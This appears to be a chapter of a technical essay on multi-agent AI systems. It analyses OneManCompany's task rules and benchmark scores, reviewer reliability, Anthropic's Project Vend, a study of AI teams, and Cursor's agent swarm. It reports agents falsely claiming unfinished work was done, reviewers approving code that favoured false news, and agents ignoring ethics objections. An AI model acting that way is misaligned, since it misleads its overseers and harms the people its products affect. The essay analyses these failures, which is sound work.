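Nobody has to change the existing dependencies. Task 4 still waits for task 3, and task 3 now finishes only when tasks 7 and 8 do. Task 7 changes the finished checkout page without reopening task 2. When the COO accepts both new tasks, task 3 finishes automatically and work on the customer-service screen can start. The full test and the final checks by the executive assistant and the owner come after that.

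This is a good answer to the refund problem, and a fixed workflow such as MetaGPT's couldn't have produced it. But if the COO had only read the code instead of testing a partial return, it might have accepted the function.

Yu and colleagues describe a real case that went much the same way. The company built a web fighting game, and a human tester found broken animations, caused by sheets of character images that had been cut up wrongly. The COO and the executive assistant decided to give the art designer a new skill for cutting up the sheets. The designer redid the images, and the game developer added them to the game.

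### Cancelled and rejected tasks

The payment example worked because the COO put the new tasks underneath the rejected one. Yu and colleagues describe a slightly different approach, where the system tries a new split "under the same parent". If the COO had put tasks 7 and 8 beside task 3, directly under "Refunds", task 3 would have remained a failed subtask. Every subtask has to be resolved, so "Refunds" could not finish even if tasks 7 and 8 worked perfectly. It would still need the original refund function to be accepted, which is impossible with this provider.

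According to OneManCompany's guide, rejected work goes back to the employee for revision. This fits the resolution rule, since the same task can later be accepted. But revision helps only if the employee can do the task as described.

Cancelling a task causes more trouble, because a cancelled task can never become accepted or finished and the rule has no exception for it. If the COO cancelled the refund function, "Refunds" could never be resolved, and neither could the project.

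Cancellation also spreads to every task that depends on the cancelled one. The customer-service screen depends on the refund function, and the full test depends on the customer-service screen, so cancelling the refund function would cancel both. In the previous section's plan, the planner cancelled task 3 and made the later tasks wait for its replacement, but none of OneManCompany's five actions is defined as redirecting an existing dependency. The COO could create new versions of the lost tasks, but the cancelled ones would remain in the tree and prevent it from being resolved. The owner could start a new round from the top, but that is a lot of work to drop one task.

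The software may well treat cancelled tasks more leniently than the formula does. Counting every cancelled task as resolved would be risky, because a company could then finish any project by cancelling the difficult tasks. A better rule would require the supervisor to record why a task was cancelled, and would count it as resolved only if the project no longer needs it or another accepted task has replaced it.

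### Limits that stop the work

Three limits, which the user can change, prevent a project from running for ever:

- After three rounds of review, a task goes to a higher supervisor.
- A task that runs for more than 3,600 seconds, or one hour, fails.
- If the total cost exceeds the budget, the project pauses.

OneManCompany also limits the number of retries, after which a failed task goes to a supervisor. Each employee's settings can also limit retries, time and the depth of subtasks, according to OneManCompany's *Vessel + Talent System* page. Yu and colleagues conclude from the three main limits that every round of work ends within a bounded time and cost, provided that the models, tools and outside services obey the timeout.

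This argument depends mainly on the budget. A one-hour limit per task doesn't cap the length of the whole project if agents can keep creating tasks, and Yu and colleagues set no limit on how many parts a task can have. Suppose the shop's budget is $50 and every attempt at a task costs at least 25 cents. The company can make at most about 200 attempts before it pauses, which would take about 200 hours if each one ran for the full hour and none overlapped.

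But the paper allows a task to cost nothing, as a script on the shop's own computer might. Free attempts never use up the budget, so the budget can't limit them. Limiting the depth of subtasks doesn't solve this either, because a task can still have any number of subtasks at the same depth. A maximum number of tasks per project would close the gap and be simple to add.

These limits guarantee that work will stop, but not that it will succeed. After three unsuccessful reviews, the shop's refund function still doesn't work, though a supervisor knows about it. After an hour, the task has failed. When the money runs out, the project stays paused until the owner raises the budget or gives up.

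Whether the work converges on something the owner wants is a separate matter. The owner can reject or redirect a plan, add requirements while work is going on, and decide when to start another round or stop. Yu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a person can abandon a bad plan early and knows things that the agents don't, but they admit that it makes convergence depend on that person's judgment. An owner who asks for a new feature every week can keep the company working until the money runs out. Still, the owner has the authority to end a dispute, which nobody has in free negotiation.

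The paper also lists seven invariants, which are properties that should hold at every moment of a project:

| Invariant | What it means |
|---|---|
| DAG invariant | the arrows of both kinds together never form a circle |
| Mutual exclusion | no employee runs two tasks at once |
| Schedule idempotency | scheduling a task twice doesn't make it run twice |
| Review termination | a parent gets at most three reviews before the matter goes to a higher supervisor |
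| Cascade completeness | cancelling a task cancels everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly |
| Dependency completeness | whenever a task is resolved, the program looks for tasks that can now start |
| Recovery correctness | after a crash, interrupted tasks become pending again and the project resumes |

Most of these guarantees are good bookkeeping, which matters in a project that runs overnight. The third and the last aren't fully consistent. Yu and colleagues say a crash never causes a task to run twice, but an interrupted task becomes pending and starts again. If the computer crashed after the full test had bought a shirt with real money, the restarted test might buy another.

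The paper gives no explicit proof that the system can't deadlock. The argument seems to rest on the DAG invariant and dependency completeness. Tasks that wait for one another in a circle ought to appear as a cycle in the graph, which the invariant forbids, and dependency completeness is supposed to ensure that no task stays pending forever.

### A deadlock that the check misses

A project with four tasks can show that the check for circles is not enough. This example and the repair below are derived here from the paper's published rules and do not appear in the paper.

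Suppose the COO creates task A for taking payments and task B for refunds, and gives each to a different employee. The employee on A adds a subtask *a*, the checkout page, and makes it wait for B because the page has to explain how refunds work. The employee on B adds a subtask *b*, the refund function, and makes it wait for A because it needs a payment to refund. Each choice is reasonable on its own.

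```
Arrows that the program checks      What has to wait for what

A → a    a is a subtask of A        A waits for a
B → b    b is a subtask of B        a waits for B
B → a    a depends on B             B waits for b
A → b    b depends on A             b waits for A
```

In the left-hand column, every arrow runs from a capital letter to a small one, so the arrows can't form a circle and the program allows all four. The right-hand column does form a circle. A can't finish before *a*, which can't start before B is accepted. B can't finish before *b*, which can't start before A is accepted, so all four tasks will wait for ever.

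The check fails because it uses decomposition arrows that run from parent to child, the order in which agents create the tasks. A parent finishes after its children, so detecting deadlocks requires an arrow from each child's finish to its parent's.

The one-hour timeout probably wouldn't help. It limits a task's execution time, and *a* and *b* never start. A and B are on hold, and Yu and colleagues don't say whether time on hold counts as execution. If it doesn't count, the timer never runs out. If it does, A and B fail after an hour, but so does any healthy task whose subtasks take longer than that. In the payment project, "Refunds" would fail because it has to wait for two one-hour tasks in a row. Retrying A and B wouldn't remove the circle, although a supervisor would hear about the problem after the last retry.

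OneManCompany also has a deadlock detector, which marks a project as failed if the root is unresolved and every other task is terminal or blocked. In the example, A and B are holding, and *a* and *b* are pending. None of them is finished, cancelled or "blocked" in the system's sense, which requires a dependency to have failed. As the rule is worded, the detector would not mark the project as failed. It would also miss the cancelled refund function, because "Refunds" would stay on hold.

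The other limits don't apply, since nobody is spending money and there is nothing to review. The paper doesn't explain its "watchdog nudges", which may be reminders to stalled tasks, but a reminder wouldn't remove a dependency. According to the OneManCompany architecture page, the system reacts to events and doesn't keep checking for work. This deadlock produces no more events, so unless one came from outside, the project would probably wait until the owner checked on it.

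A better detector would look for an unresolved project in which no task is running, ready to start, or waiting for a review or outside input. It would find both the circle and the project that can't finish because of a cancelled task. Bernstein's *Task Lifecycle State Machine*, which describes another program for organising agents, has a separate state for tasks waiting for their subtasks. With such a state, a developer could set a longer time limit for waiting than for working.

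It is hard to say how often this would happen in practice. The paper illustrates dependencies with a front-end task that waits for another task under the same parent, and all the dependencies in the guide's example project also connect tasks with the same parent. But the paper's formal definition lets a dependency connect any two tasks in the tree, and neither the paper nor the guide forbids the ones between A and B's subtasks. The example with A and B shows a gap in the published argument, but the software itself may not hang. It might contain a check that the documents don't mention, or the supervising model might detect the problem and remove a dependency.

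### Repairing the rule

The simplest fix is to allow dependencies only between subtasks of the same parent, and to forbid cycles among them. At least one other project instructs its agents to follow the first rule (dozybot001, *Dependency Rules*). In the example, *b* could then not wait for A, so the COO would have to decide whether refunds or payments came first, or divide the work differently.

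An unfinished project can't deadlock, because its dependencies can't form a circle. At least one of the unfinished subtasks at the top of the tree isn't waiting for another. If they all were, following the dependencies backwards would eventually lead to the same task twice, which would be a circle. If the subtask that isn't waiting has subtasks of its own, the same argument applies to them. The tree is finite, so repeating this step ends at a task that has no subtasks, and neither it nor any task above it is waiting for another. Somebody can start, continue or review that task.

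The argument does not cover failed and cancelled tasks, which need the retry limits and a better rule for cancellation. It also assumes that an employee whose task is on hold can take another one. Otherwise the payments programmer, whose task 3 is on hold, could never start task 8.

The repair can make a project slower. In the original payment plan, the refund function waits only for the payment module, which has a different parent. Under the stricter rule, the COO would have to make all of "Refunds" wait for all of "Taking payments", so the refund function would also wait for the checkout page, which it doesn't need. If each of the five tasks takes an hour, the project takes five hours instead of four, which is no faster than a single agent. The COO could avoid the extra hour by removing the two headings and putting all five tasks directly under the root, but the headings are useful in a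 project with hundreds of tasks.

For large projects, a developer could keep dependencies between branches and correct the check instead. The program would treat the start and finish of each task as separate points and draw four kinds of arrow:

1. from a task's start to its own finish
2. from a parent's start to each subtask's start
3. from each subtask's finish to its parent's finish
4. from a task's finish to the start of any task that depends on it

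The deadlock then shows up as a circle of dependencies. A must finish before *b* can start, *b* must finish before B can finish, B must finish before *a* can start, and *a* must finish before A can finish. The program would reject whichever dependency completed the circle, and the employee who tried to add it would have to find another arrangement. The original payment plan contains no circle, so it would pass unchanged and still take four hours.

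## OneManCompany's test results, and how far a reviewing agent can be trusted

The gap in the argument about deadlock would matter less if OneManCompany worked well in practice. Yu and colleagues tested it on 50 software projects, where it scored 84.67%, about 15 percentage points more than the best single agent they compared it with. But OneManCompany also used a newer model than that agent, and nobody has measured how much of the lead comes from organising agents as a company.

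### PRDBench

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50 projects as a benchmark called PRDBench in *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation*. They took the project ideas from users' requests, university courses and theses. Each project has a requirements document, 105 lines long on average, and a test plan. One project asks for a program that decides where to put a logistics centre for the McDonald's restaurants in Anhui province, China. Its test plan checks, for example, that the centre lies between 115 and 120 degrees of longitude and that a chart shows the restaurants in blue and the centre in red.

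Coding agents wrote the requirements, the detailed tests and a trial version of each program. People then ran the tests and sent back any faults for correction. Fu and colleagues kept only projects that had gone through at least five rounds of corrections, and deleted the trial programs so that the agents under test would start from scratch. These projects are much larger than the ones used to test MetaGPT. A single agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 3,000 lines per project, while MetaGPT's programs averaged 251 lines.

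The test plans contain 1,258 checks. In 732 of them, a judge model types commands into the program and looks at the output. Another 408 are unit tests, which test individual functions, and 118 compare files. The judge gives 2 marks if the result is right, 1 if the program runs but the result is wrong, and 0 if the program fails to run. Fu and colleagues trained a model specially for this, and its marks matched people's 92.7% of the time on programs by agents it had not encountered in training.

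The agents receive the test plan together with the requirements, so they can try many of the checks before they hand in their work. Every system has this advantage, but it probably helps most where agents test and revise a lot. It also makes reviewing unusually easy. In the payment project, by contrast, the COO received no list of checks that included returning one shirt out of three.

Fu and colleagues also tried withholding the test plan. The judge then had to adapt the tests to each program, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether a mistake was the agents' or the judge's. They consider the version with the test plan more reliable, and Yu and colleagues used that version.

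### The scores

The table shows OneManCompany and the four best of the twelve baselines. A minimal agent is a model in a simple loop with tools for editing files and running code.

| System | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OneManCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 84.67% |
| Minimal agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.19% |
| Minimal agent | GPT-5.2 | 62.49% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 62.09% |
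| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.65% |

The 84.67% score is most likely the share of checks passed in each project, averaged over the 50 projects. Yu and colleagues call it a success rate and define it as the percentage of tasks completed, but that can't be right, because 84.67% of 50 projects is 42.3 projects. The benchmark paper calls the same baseline figures an "average pass rate". The score doesn't seem to be a share of all 1,258 checks either, since 1,065 passes would give 84.66% and 1,066 would give 84.74%. It is unclear how a mark of 1 counts towards the score.

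A system could therefore score about 85% by completing 42 projects perfectly and failing most of the checks in the other eight, or by leaving a few faults in all 50. The published score would be the same, although the difference would matter a great deal to a customer.

OneManCompany's 50 projects cost $345.59, an average of $6.91 each. Yu and colleagues say they couldn't compare this with the baselines because PRDBench had not reported the baselines' costs. A rough comparison should be possible, because the current version of the benchmark paper lists the tokens that most of the agents used and plots their scores against price in dollars. The minimal agent with Sonnet 4.5 read an average of 4.2 million tokens per project and wrote 45,000, while Claude Code read 6.5 million and wrote 32,000, so single agents were not cheap either.

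### What could explain the lead

Yu and colleagues copied the baseline scores from the benchmark paper rather than running the baselines themselves. OneManCompany's specialist agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the best baseline used its predecessor.

The software around a model also affects the score. When both used Sonnet 4.5, the minimal agent scored 12.5 points more than Claude Code. OneManCompany changed both the model and the software, so it could have gained 15.5 points even if the company structure contributed nothing. Measuring the structure's contribution would require running a single agent with Sonnet 4.6 on the same projects. When Xiang and colleagues made that kind of comparison with Codex, delegation brought only a small gain.

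The test also involved little hiring. At the start of the first project, the human resources agent recruited a software engineer, a software architect and a code reviewer. Yu and colleagues mention no later hires. They describe every project as one where neither the team nor the workflow is known beforehand, but the company already had its team from the second project onwards. It may also have carried lessons from one project to the next, as it is designed to. In that case, its later scores benefited from practice that the single agents didn't get, which is a different advantage from dividing the work well.

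Yu and colleagues credit the score to the changing task tree, the review gate and the mix of agents from different makers. They did not test the system with any of these removed, and they say that how much each part contributes is an open question.

PRDBench is also a weak test of whether a system can adapt. The requirements are detailed and never change, and people have checked the tests against them, so a discovery like the refund problem should be rare. OneManCompany's score is good evidence that it can build medium-sized programs from a clear description, but little evidence of how it copes when the description turns out to be wrong.

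### Four other projects

Yu and colleagues also describe four projects outside the benchmark, and the company did hire new specialists for each. A researcher and a writer produced an article on popular AI agent software in under ten minutes, for $4.48. Another team retold two episodes of the television series *Peaky Blinders* with animal characters, in 16 illustrated and narrated scenes, for $1.57. A third spent just under an hour and $16.26 on a survey of world models for robots (models that predict how an environment will change) and added three research proposals. The fourth project was the fighting game with the broken animations.

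Yu and colleagues checked that the links in the article and the papers in the survey were real, and judged one of the research proposals to be novel. But they chose the projects and assessed most of the results themselves, and they don't report how any other system did on the same work.

The game is the most informative of the four because the art designer produced faulty images. The company's rules let the game developer start only after a supervisor had accepted the images, so if the company followed those rules, the supervisor's review missed the faults or let them pass.

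### What a review gate can achieve

Even a reviewer that misses some faults can make a large difference to a long project. Suppose a project has 20 tasks, and the workers have a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. Without review, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Now add a reviewer that catches 80% of the wrong results and never rejects a right one. Of every 100 results, 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The reviewer rejects eight of the wrong ones and accepts the other 92 results, so an accepted result is right with a probability of 90/92, or about 98%. Workers redo whatever the reviewer rejects, and the new results go through the same review. The probability that all 20 tasks are right rises to 64%. If the reviewer catches only half of the wrong results, it is 34%. In general:

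```
chance that an accepted result is right  =  (1 − e) / (1 − e × c)

e   chance that a worker gets a task wrong
c   share of wrong results that the reviewer catches
```

With the better reviewer, the workers need only slightly more attempts, about 22 on average instead of 20, though the 22 reviews also add to the cost.

Real reviewers sometimes reject good work. If this one rejected 10% of correct results, the workers would need about 24 attempts, and the chance of getting everything right would fall only slightly, to 61%. But this assumes that a second attempt is as good as the first, and PRDBench provides some evidence that it may not be. After the first round, Fu and colleagues gave each agent the judge's report and let it revise its programs. Eight of the twelve agents improved, with Claude Code rising from 56.65% to 70.25%, but the other four got worse. The minimal agent with Sonnet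 4.5, which had been the best, fell from 69.19% to 56.40%. Fu and colleagues explain that agents often break working parts of a program while repairing others. A reviewer therefore has to recheck the whole result after a revision, including the parts it had no complaint about.

The calculation also assumes that another attempt can succeed, which wasn't true of the refund function. And mistakes are rarely independent in a project whose tasks build on one another.

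### Mistakes that worker and reviewer share

A larger problem is that some mistakes are much harder for a particular reviewer to catch than others. Suppose the payments programmer assumes that the new provider can make partial refunds, because nearly every provider described in its model's training data can. A reviewer built on the same model learned about payment providers from the same data, so even with a different job title and instructions, it will probably make the same assumption and find nothing wrong with the code.

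In the example with 20 tasks, suppose half of the workers' mistakes are of this kind and the reviewer misses all of them but catches 80% of the rest. It then catches 40% of all mistakes, and the chance that every task is right falls from 64% to 28%. A second reviewer with the same blind spots raises this to 33%, and even a hundred such reviewers can't raise it above 34%. But two reviewers that each independently catch 80% of all mistakes would raise it to 92%. A developer adding a second reviewer should therefore look for one that makes different mistakes from the first.

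Choosing a reviewing model from another company is a reasonable start. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models are also more likely to give the same wrong answer, so rival companies' models may make more similar mistakes as they improve.

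The choice of models can greatly affect how often two models make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models on difficult science questions and measures how often both give the same wrong answer, out of the cases in which at least one is wrong. In four example pairs, this rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

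Even models from different developers can make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the answers to 568 forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting because almost everyone fails to predict surprising events, but that applies to people as well.

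These studies tested models on answering questions, but a reviewing agent can often try out the work. If the COO makes a test purchase and returns one shirt, the provider will refuse the partial refund regardless of what the COO's model predicts. The reviewer still has to think of that test and run it on the provider's real system.

In the PRDBench test, OneManCompany mixed models. Its founding agents, including the COO, ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and at least two of the three specialists worked in Claude Code. This may have reduced the number of shared mistakes, but Flash Lite is a small, cheap model and may have missed faults that a stronger reviewer would have caught. Yu and colleagues' results don't include how often supervisors rejected work or how often those rejections were right, which would be the most direct evidence about the review gate.

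### A manager agent in a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a manager agent in a very small real business. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided whether to grant Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

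After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests but approved about eight times as many. That ratio alone doesn't mean that Cash was too lenient, since a perfect reviewer in the example with 20 tasks would accept nine results for every one it rejected. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which is more revealing than the ratio because it means the shop was still giving up revenue in other ways.

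Anthropic concluded that the manager had not helped much and might have done harm. It noted that Cash had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius, as one would expect when both ran on the same model. For example, both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

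The shop did improve in the second phase, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a set procedure for new product requests, which required Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but the offers were realistic. The research tools also helped. Another new agent, which designed and sold clothing, was more successful than the manager. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

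Project Vend's results favour fixed workflows, at least for routine decisions. A required step made Claudius look up facts that it had previously guessed, while the manager mostly contributed another opinion from the same model. But the experiment was informal. Anthropic changed several things at once and didn't run a second shop without a manager for comparison. Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of haggling, which would have helped the shop under any management.

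### Business results and ethics

Reviewing agents may also approve work that does what the customer asked but harms other people. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, a comparison that the OneManCompany test lacks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

They used 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution is likely to be unethical. In ten, a client asks a consultancy for a business plan. Each of these is based on a real case in which a US agency took action against companies. For example, a bank wants to earn more from loans, and its data show that poor households and some minority communities are its most profitable customers. The other two tasks are software projects. One program recommends news articles, and false stories attract the most readers.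 The other decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

Each solution received two scores from 0 to 1, one for business and one for ethics. Language models marked the business plans, judging ethics by the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. For the software, the researchers measured the results directly, for instance by counting article views and false stories.

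On the loan task, Shen and colleagues report that a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. It refused to target vulnerable customers and instead suggested programmes to improve their finances. The team scored 0.8 and 0.35. It proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them automatic refinancing, which would keep them borrowing for longer.

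The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than the single agents, first with Opus 4.1 and then with its successor, Opus 4.5.

| Task | Business, 4.1 | Ethics, 4.1 | Business, 4.5 | Ethics, 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused to write a plan more often than teams did, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical. But this explains only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks with Opus 4.1. People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them also found the teams' plans less ethical.

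Shen and colleagues trace the gap partly to the division of work. A single agent saw the whole problem and nearly always considered the ethics. In a team, agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did those jobs without considering the ethics. The web shop could have the same problem if one agent writes the code for the second charge and assumes that whoever is working on the checkout page has asked customers for their consent.

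The other cause was that agents failed to correct one another. In the consultancy, agents who raised ethical concerns often got no answer, and their colleagues left them out of later emails. In the software team, each piece of code needed another agent's approval, but reviewers generally ran the existing tests and accepted the work. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that favoured false stories and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had itself written a more balanced method, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict between the two.

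Shen and colleagues describe a news project in which one agent wrote in the documentation that the program would limit misinformation, while another wrote code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20% for a single agent. Each part might have passed a separate review, but anyone who looked at the recommended articles would have noticed the problem.

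These reviewers were fellow programmers. OneManCompany's COO oversees the whole project and might do better, but a hierarchy alone is unlikely to be enough. The researchers tried 90 consultancies, some with managers and some without, and the structure had little effect on ethics. In the paper's introduction, they also mention experiments in which simple forms of review failed to close the gap, but they give no results from them.

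The choice of model mattered much more. With Opus 4.5, the gap between agents working alone and in teams almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, but GPT-4.1 wrote unethical plans even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send their emails in the right format. By late 2026 developers had newer models, and the gap may be smaller with them. Developers would still need to test the whole team, because a better-behaved model does not always narrow the gap. On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, but the gap stayed the same.

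## Cursor: from equal agents to planners and workers

Most of the teams described so far had a few agents and worked for minutes or hours. The coding company Cursor had about 2,000 agents working at once on a single web browser, and kept the system running for a week. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, gave these figures in an interview published as *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026).

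Lin has also described the designs that failed, including a team of equals and a team that planned everything in advance, which are close to the two approaches that OneManCompany criticises. But these are a company's reports on its own product. (SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026.)

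The browser began as Lin's side project in late 2025. A browser is an enormous program, but public standards describe in detail what it has to do, and anyone can see whether a page looks right. Lin asked one agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to plan a browser engine and then kept telling it to continue. It wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the whole project, and often reported success when it was far from finished. Lin then had the agent draw a dependency graph and manually started other agents on the parts that could be built in parallel. They produced more code, but the results weren't much better, because the agents had no way to communicate or to comment on the project as a whole.

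### Equal agents and a shared file

Cursor's first real team of agents had no manager. In the January 2026 post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin explains that planning ahead seemed too rigid for a large project. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. Only one agent at a time could hold the lock on the file, and the others had to wait.

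Suppose the web shop's file lists the payment module as unclaimed. Two agents could read that line at the same moment and both start on the module. A lock prevents this by letting one agent write its name before the other can look. This works well if every agent releases the lock promptly, but Cursor's agents held it too long or forgot to release it. Some crashed while holding it, some asked for a lock they already had, and some changed the file without it. Twenty agents did the work of two or three and spent most of their time waiting, and better instructions didn't help. Ordinary software usually takes and releases locks automatically, so part of the trouble came from giving this mechanical job to language models.

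Lin then replaced the lock with a new rule, so agents no longer had to wait when another agent forgot to release the lock. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a write would fail if the file had changed since that agent last read it. If two agents tried to claim the payment module, the first would succeed and the second would have to read the file again.

This was sturdier, but the agents now made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem. Work went on for long periods without progress. The agents could settle who did what almost instantly, but they didn't choose the tasks that mattered. This is not quite the failure that the theory of non-convergence would predict, and a rule that forced the process to end would not have fixed it.

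### A manager with too many jobs

Lin then separated the roles. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's longer post from February 2026, describes the first version. A planner wrote down the approach and what the team had to deliver. An executor led the work on the plan and created tasks for workers. When the executor had finished, a judge decided whether the team had reached the goal or needed another round.

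This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted until its slowest worker finished. If 99 workers need ten minutes and one needs an hour, the round takes an hour, and on average the workers are busy for only 17.5% of it. The plan was also hard to change when agents discovered something new. Some of them went in the wrong direction and couldn't correct themselves until the next round. MetaGPT's early planning has the same weakness, and MetaGPT has no later round in which to correct it.

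Lin therefore removed the planner and let the executor plan as it went, without having to write down a plan, stick to one or wait for every worker. To prevent drift, agents had to regularly rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, and summarise their history when their context filled up. Lin also removed the judge, because agents seemed reasonably good at carrying out instructions to the end.

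The executor then began to sleep at random, stop agents that were still working and do their jobs itself. It would create only a few narrow tasks, and it claimed to have finished when it hadn't. Lin attributes this to the executor having too many jobs, including research, planning, supervision, code review and merging. That is plausible, but Lin didn't test it separately. Lin had also just removed the judge, which might have caught the false claims of completion.

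### Planners, sub-planners and workers

The design that Lin kept divides both the planning and the work. For the web shop, it might look like this:

```
Root planner               move the shop to the new provider
├── Sub-planner            taking payments
│   ├── Worker             payment module
│   └── Worker             checkout page
└── Sub-planner            refunds
    ├── Worker             refund function
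    └── Worker             customer-service screen
```

The root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can hand a large part to a sub-planner, which is fully responsible for that part and can create its own sub-planners. Workers carry out single tasks, each on its own copy of the code. They have no information about the larger project and don't communicate with one another.

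When a worker finishes, it writes one report, which Lin calls a handoff, and the system sends it to the planner that asked for the work. The report covers what the worker did, where it departed from the task, what it found and any concerns it raised. After a planner considers its part finished, it still receives these reports and can create new tasks in response.

If the refund worker discovers that the provider can't make partial refunds, it can say so in its report. The refunds planner can replace the refund function, but the checkout page belongs to the other sub-planner, so the news has to go up to the root planner and back down as a new task. This route is slower than a message between two workers, but it reaches an agent with authority over both parts.

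Lin told Willison that once a run has started, people can stop it but can't steer it. The agents would therefore have to choose a refund policy themselves, whereas OneManCompany's agents could have asked the shop's owner.

A screenshot in the interview shows the system working on the part of the browser that handles page styling. After 46 hours, one machine had nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished.

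### Why Cursor removed its integrator

An earlier version also had an integrator, an agent that merged the workers' changes and checked their quality with the whole project in view. It soon became a bottleneck because it had to handle changes from hundreds of workers. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, which would leave a single integrator 3.6 seconds for each. Lin tried changing the integrator's instructions, then removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves.

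This counts against adding a review gate at every step. In the earlier example with 20 tasks, the reviewer caused little delay because no queue formed in front of it. Cursor's experience is weaker evidence against having many agents review in parallel, each responsible for one branch of the tree, and the company later brought reviewers back.

Lin also stopped requiring every commit to be error-free. Under that rule, a typo or a changed interface could halt the whole system. Many agents left their own tasks to fix the same error and got in one another's way. Once Lin allowed small errors, other agents usually fixed them soon, and the error rate stayed "small and constant", though Lin published no figures for it.

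Even with a steady error rate, a program can be broken almost all the time. Suppose the agents make 200 commits an hour, one in twenty breaks something, and each fault lasts half an hour before somebody fixes it. Ten new faults appear every hour, and on average five are present at any moment. That average doesn't grow, but if the faults arise independently, the program is free of them less than 1% of the time. Lin therefore recommends that an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and repair it before release.

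Whether the approach works also depends on the kind of error. A compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, reports a typo to every agent that uses it. A refund policy that customers hate produces no error message, so another agent is unlikely to fix it.

### Whether the browser worked

The January post reported that the agents had written over a million lines of code in about 1,000 files, and linked to the code. Two days later, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that an attempt to compile the code failed with 34 errors, and that none of the latest 100 commits they checked compiled cleanly.

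That doesn't prove the browser had never worked. At the peak rate, a hundred commits took only six minutes, and one changed interface can cause dozens of errors. The complaint was still fair, because Cursor had published neither build instructions nor a version it knew to be sound. Apparently nobody had made the repaired snapshot that Lin's next post recommended.

By 19 January, Cursor had added instructions. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them on a Mac and got a working browser. Google's home page and Willison's own blog were legible and mostly correct, but had some obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign near the search button. In the later interview, Lin and Willison loaded pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but slow. The browser therefore worked within days of the announcement, though Willison doesn't say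 whether agents or people had repaired it.

The browser was far from complete. An agent had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because the part that runs it was unfinished. The agents had also borrowed some code that they should arguably have written. One of them imported an existing JavaScript engine, QuickJS, rather than wait for the agents who were building one. Lin blamed the instructions, which hadn't specified what the agents could borrow.

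The code was also poor. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a well-built program. It sells the tool that produced this score, but others have reached similar conclusions. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer quoted in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, called the browser "incredibly bloated". Medhurst pointed out that two other browser projects, Servo and Ladybird, do much more with about a million lines each. Cursor's had over three million by the time Software Improvement Group measured it. Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment, and one of its engineers told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents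 powered by OpenAI*, that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

According to *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026), embedding-shapes then built a rival browser in three days, working alone with one Codex agent. The browser displays ordinary pages and has 20,000 lines of code. Nobody has compared the two browsers carefully, and embedding-shapes directed the agent throughout. Still, the result suggests that Cursor's agents wrote far more code than they needed for what their browser could do.

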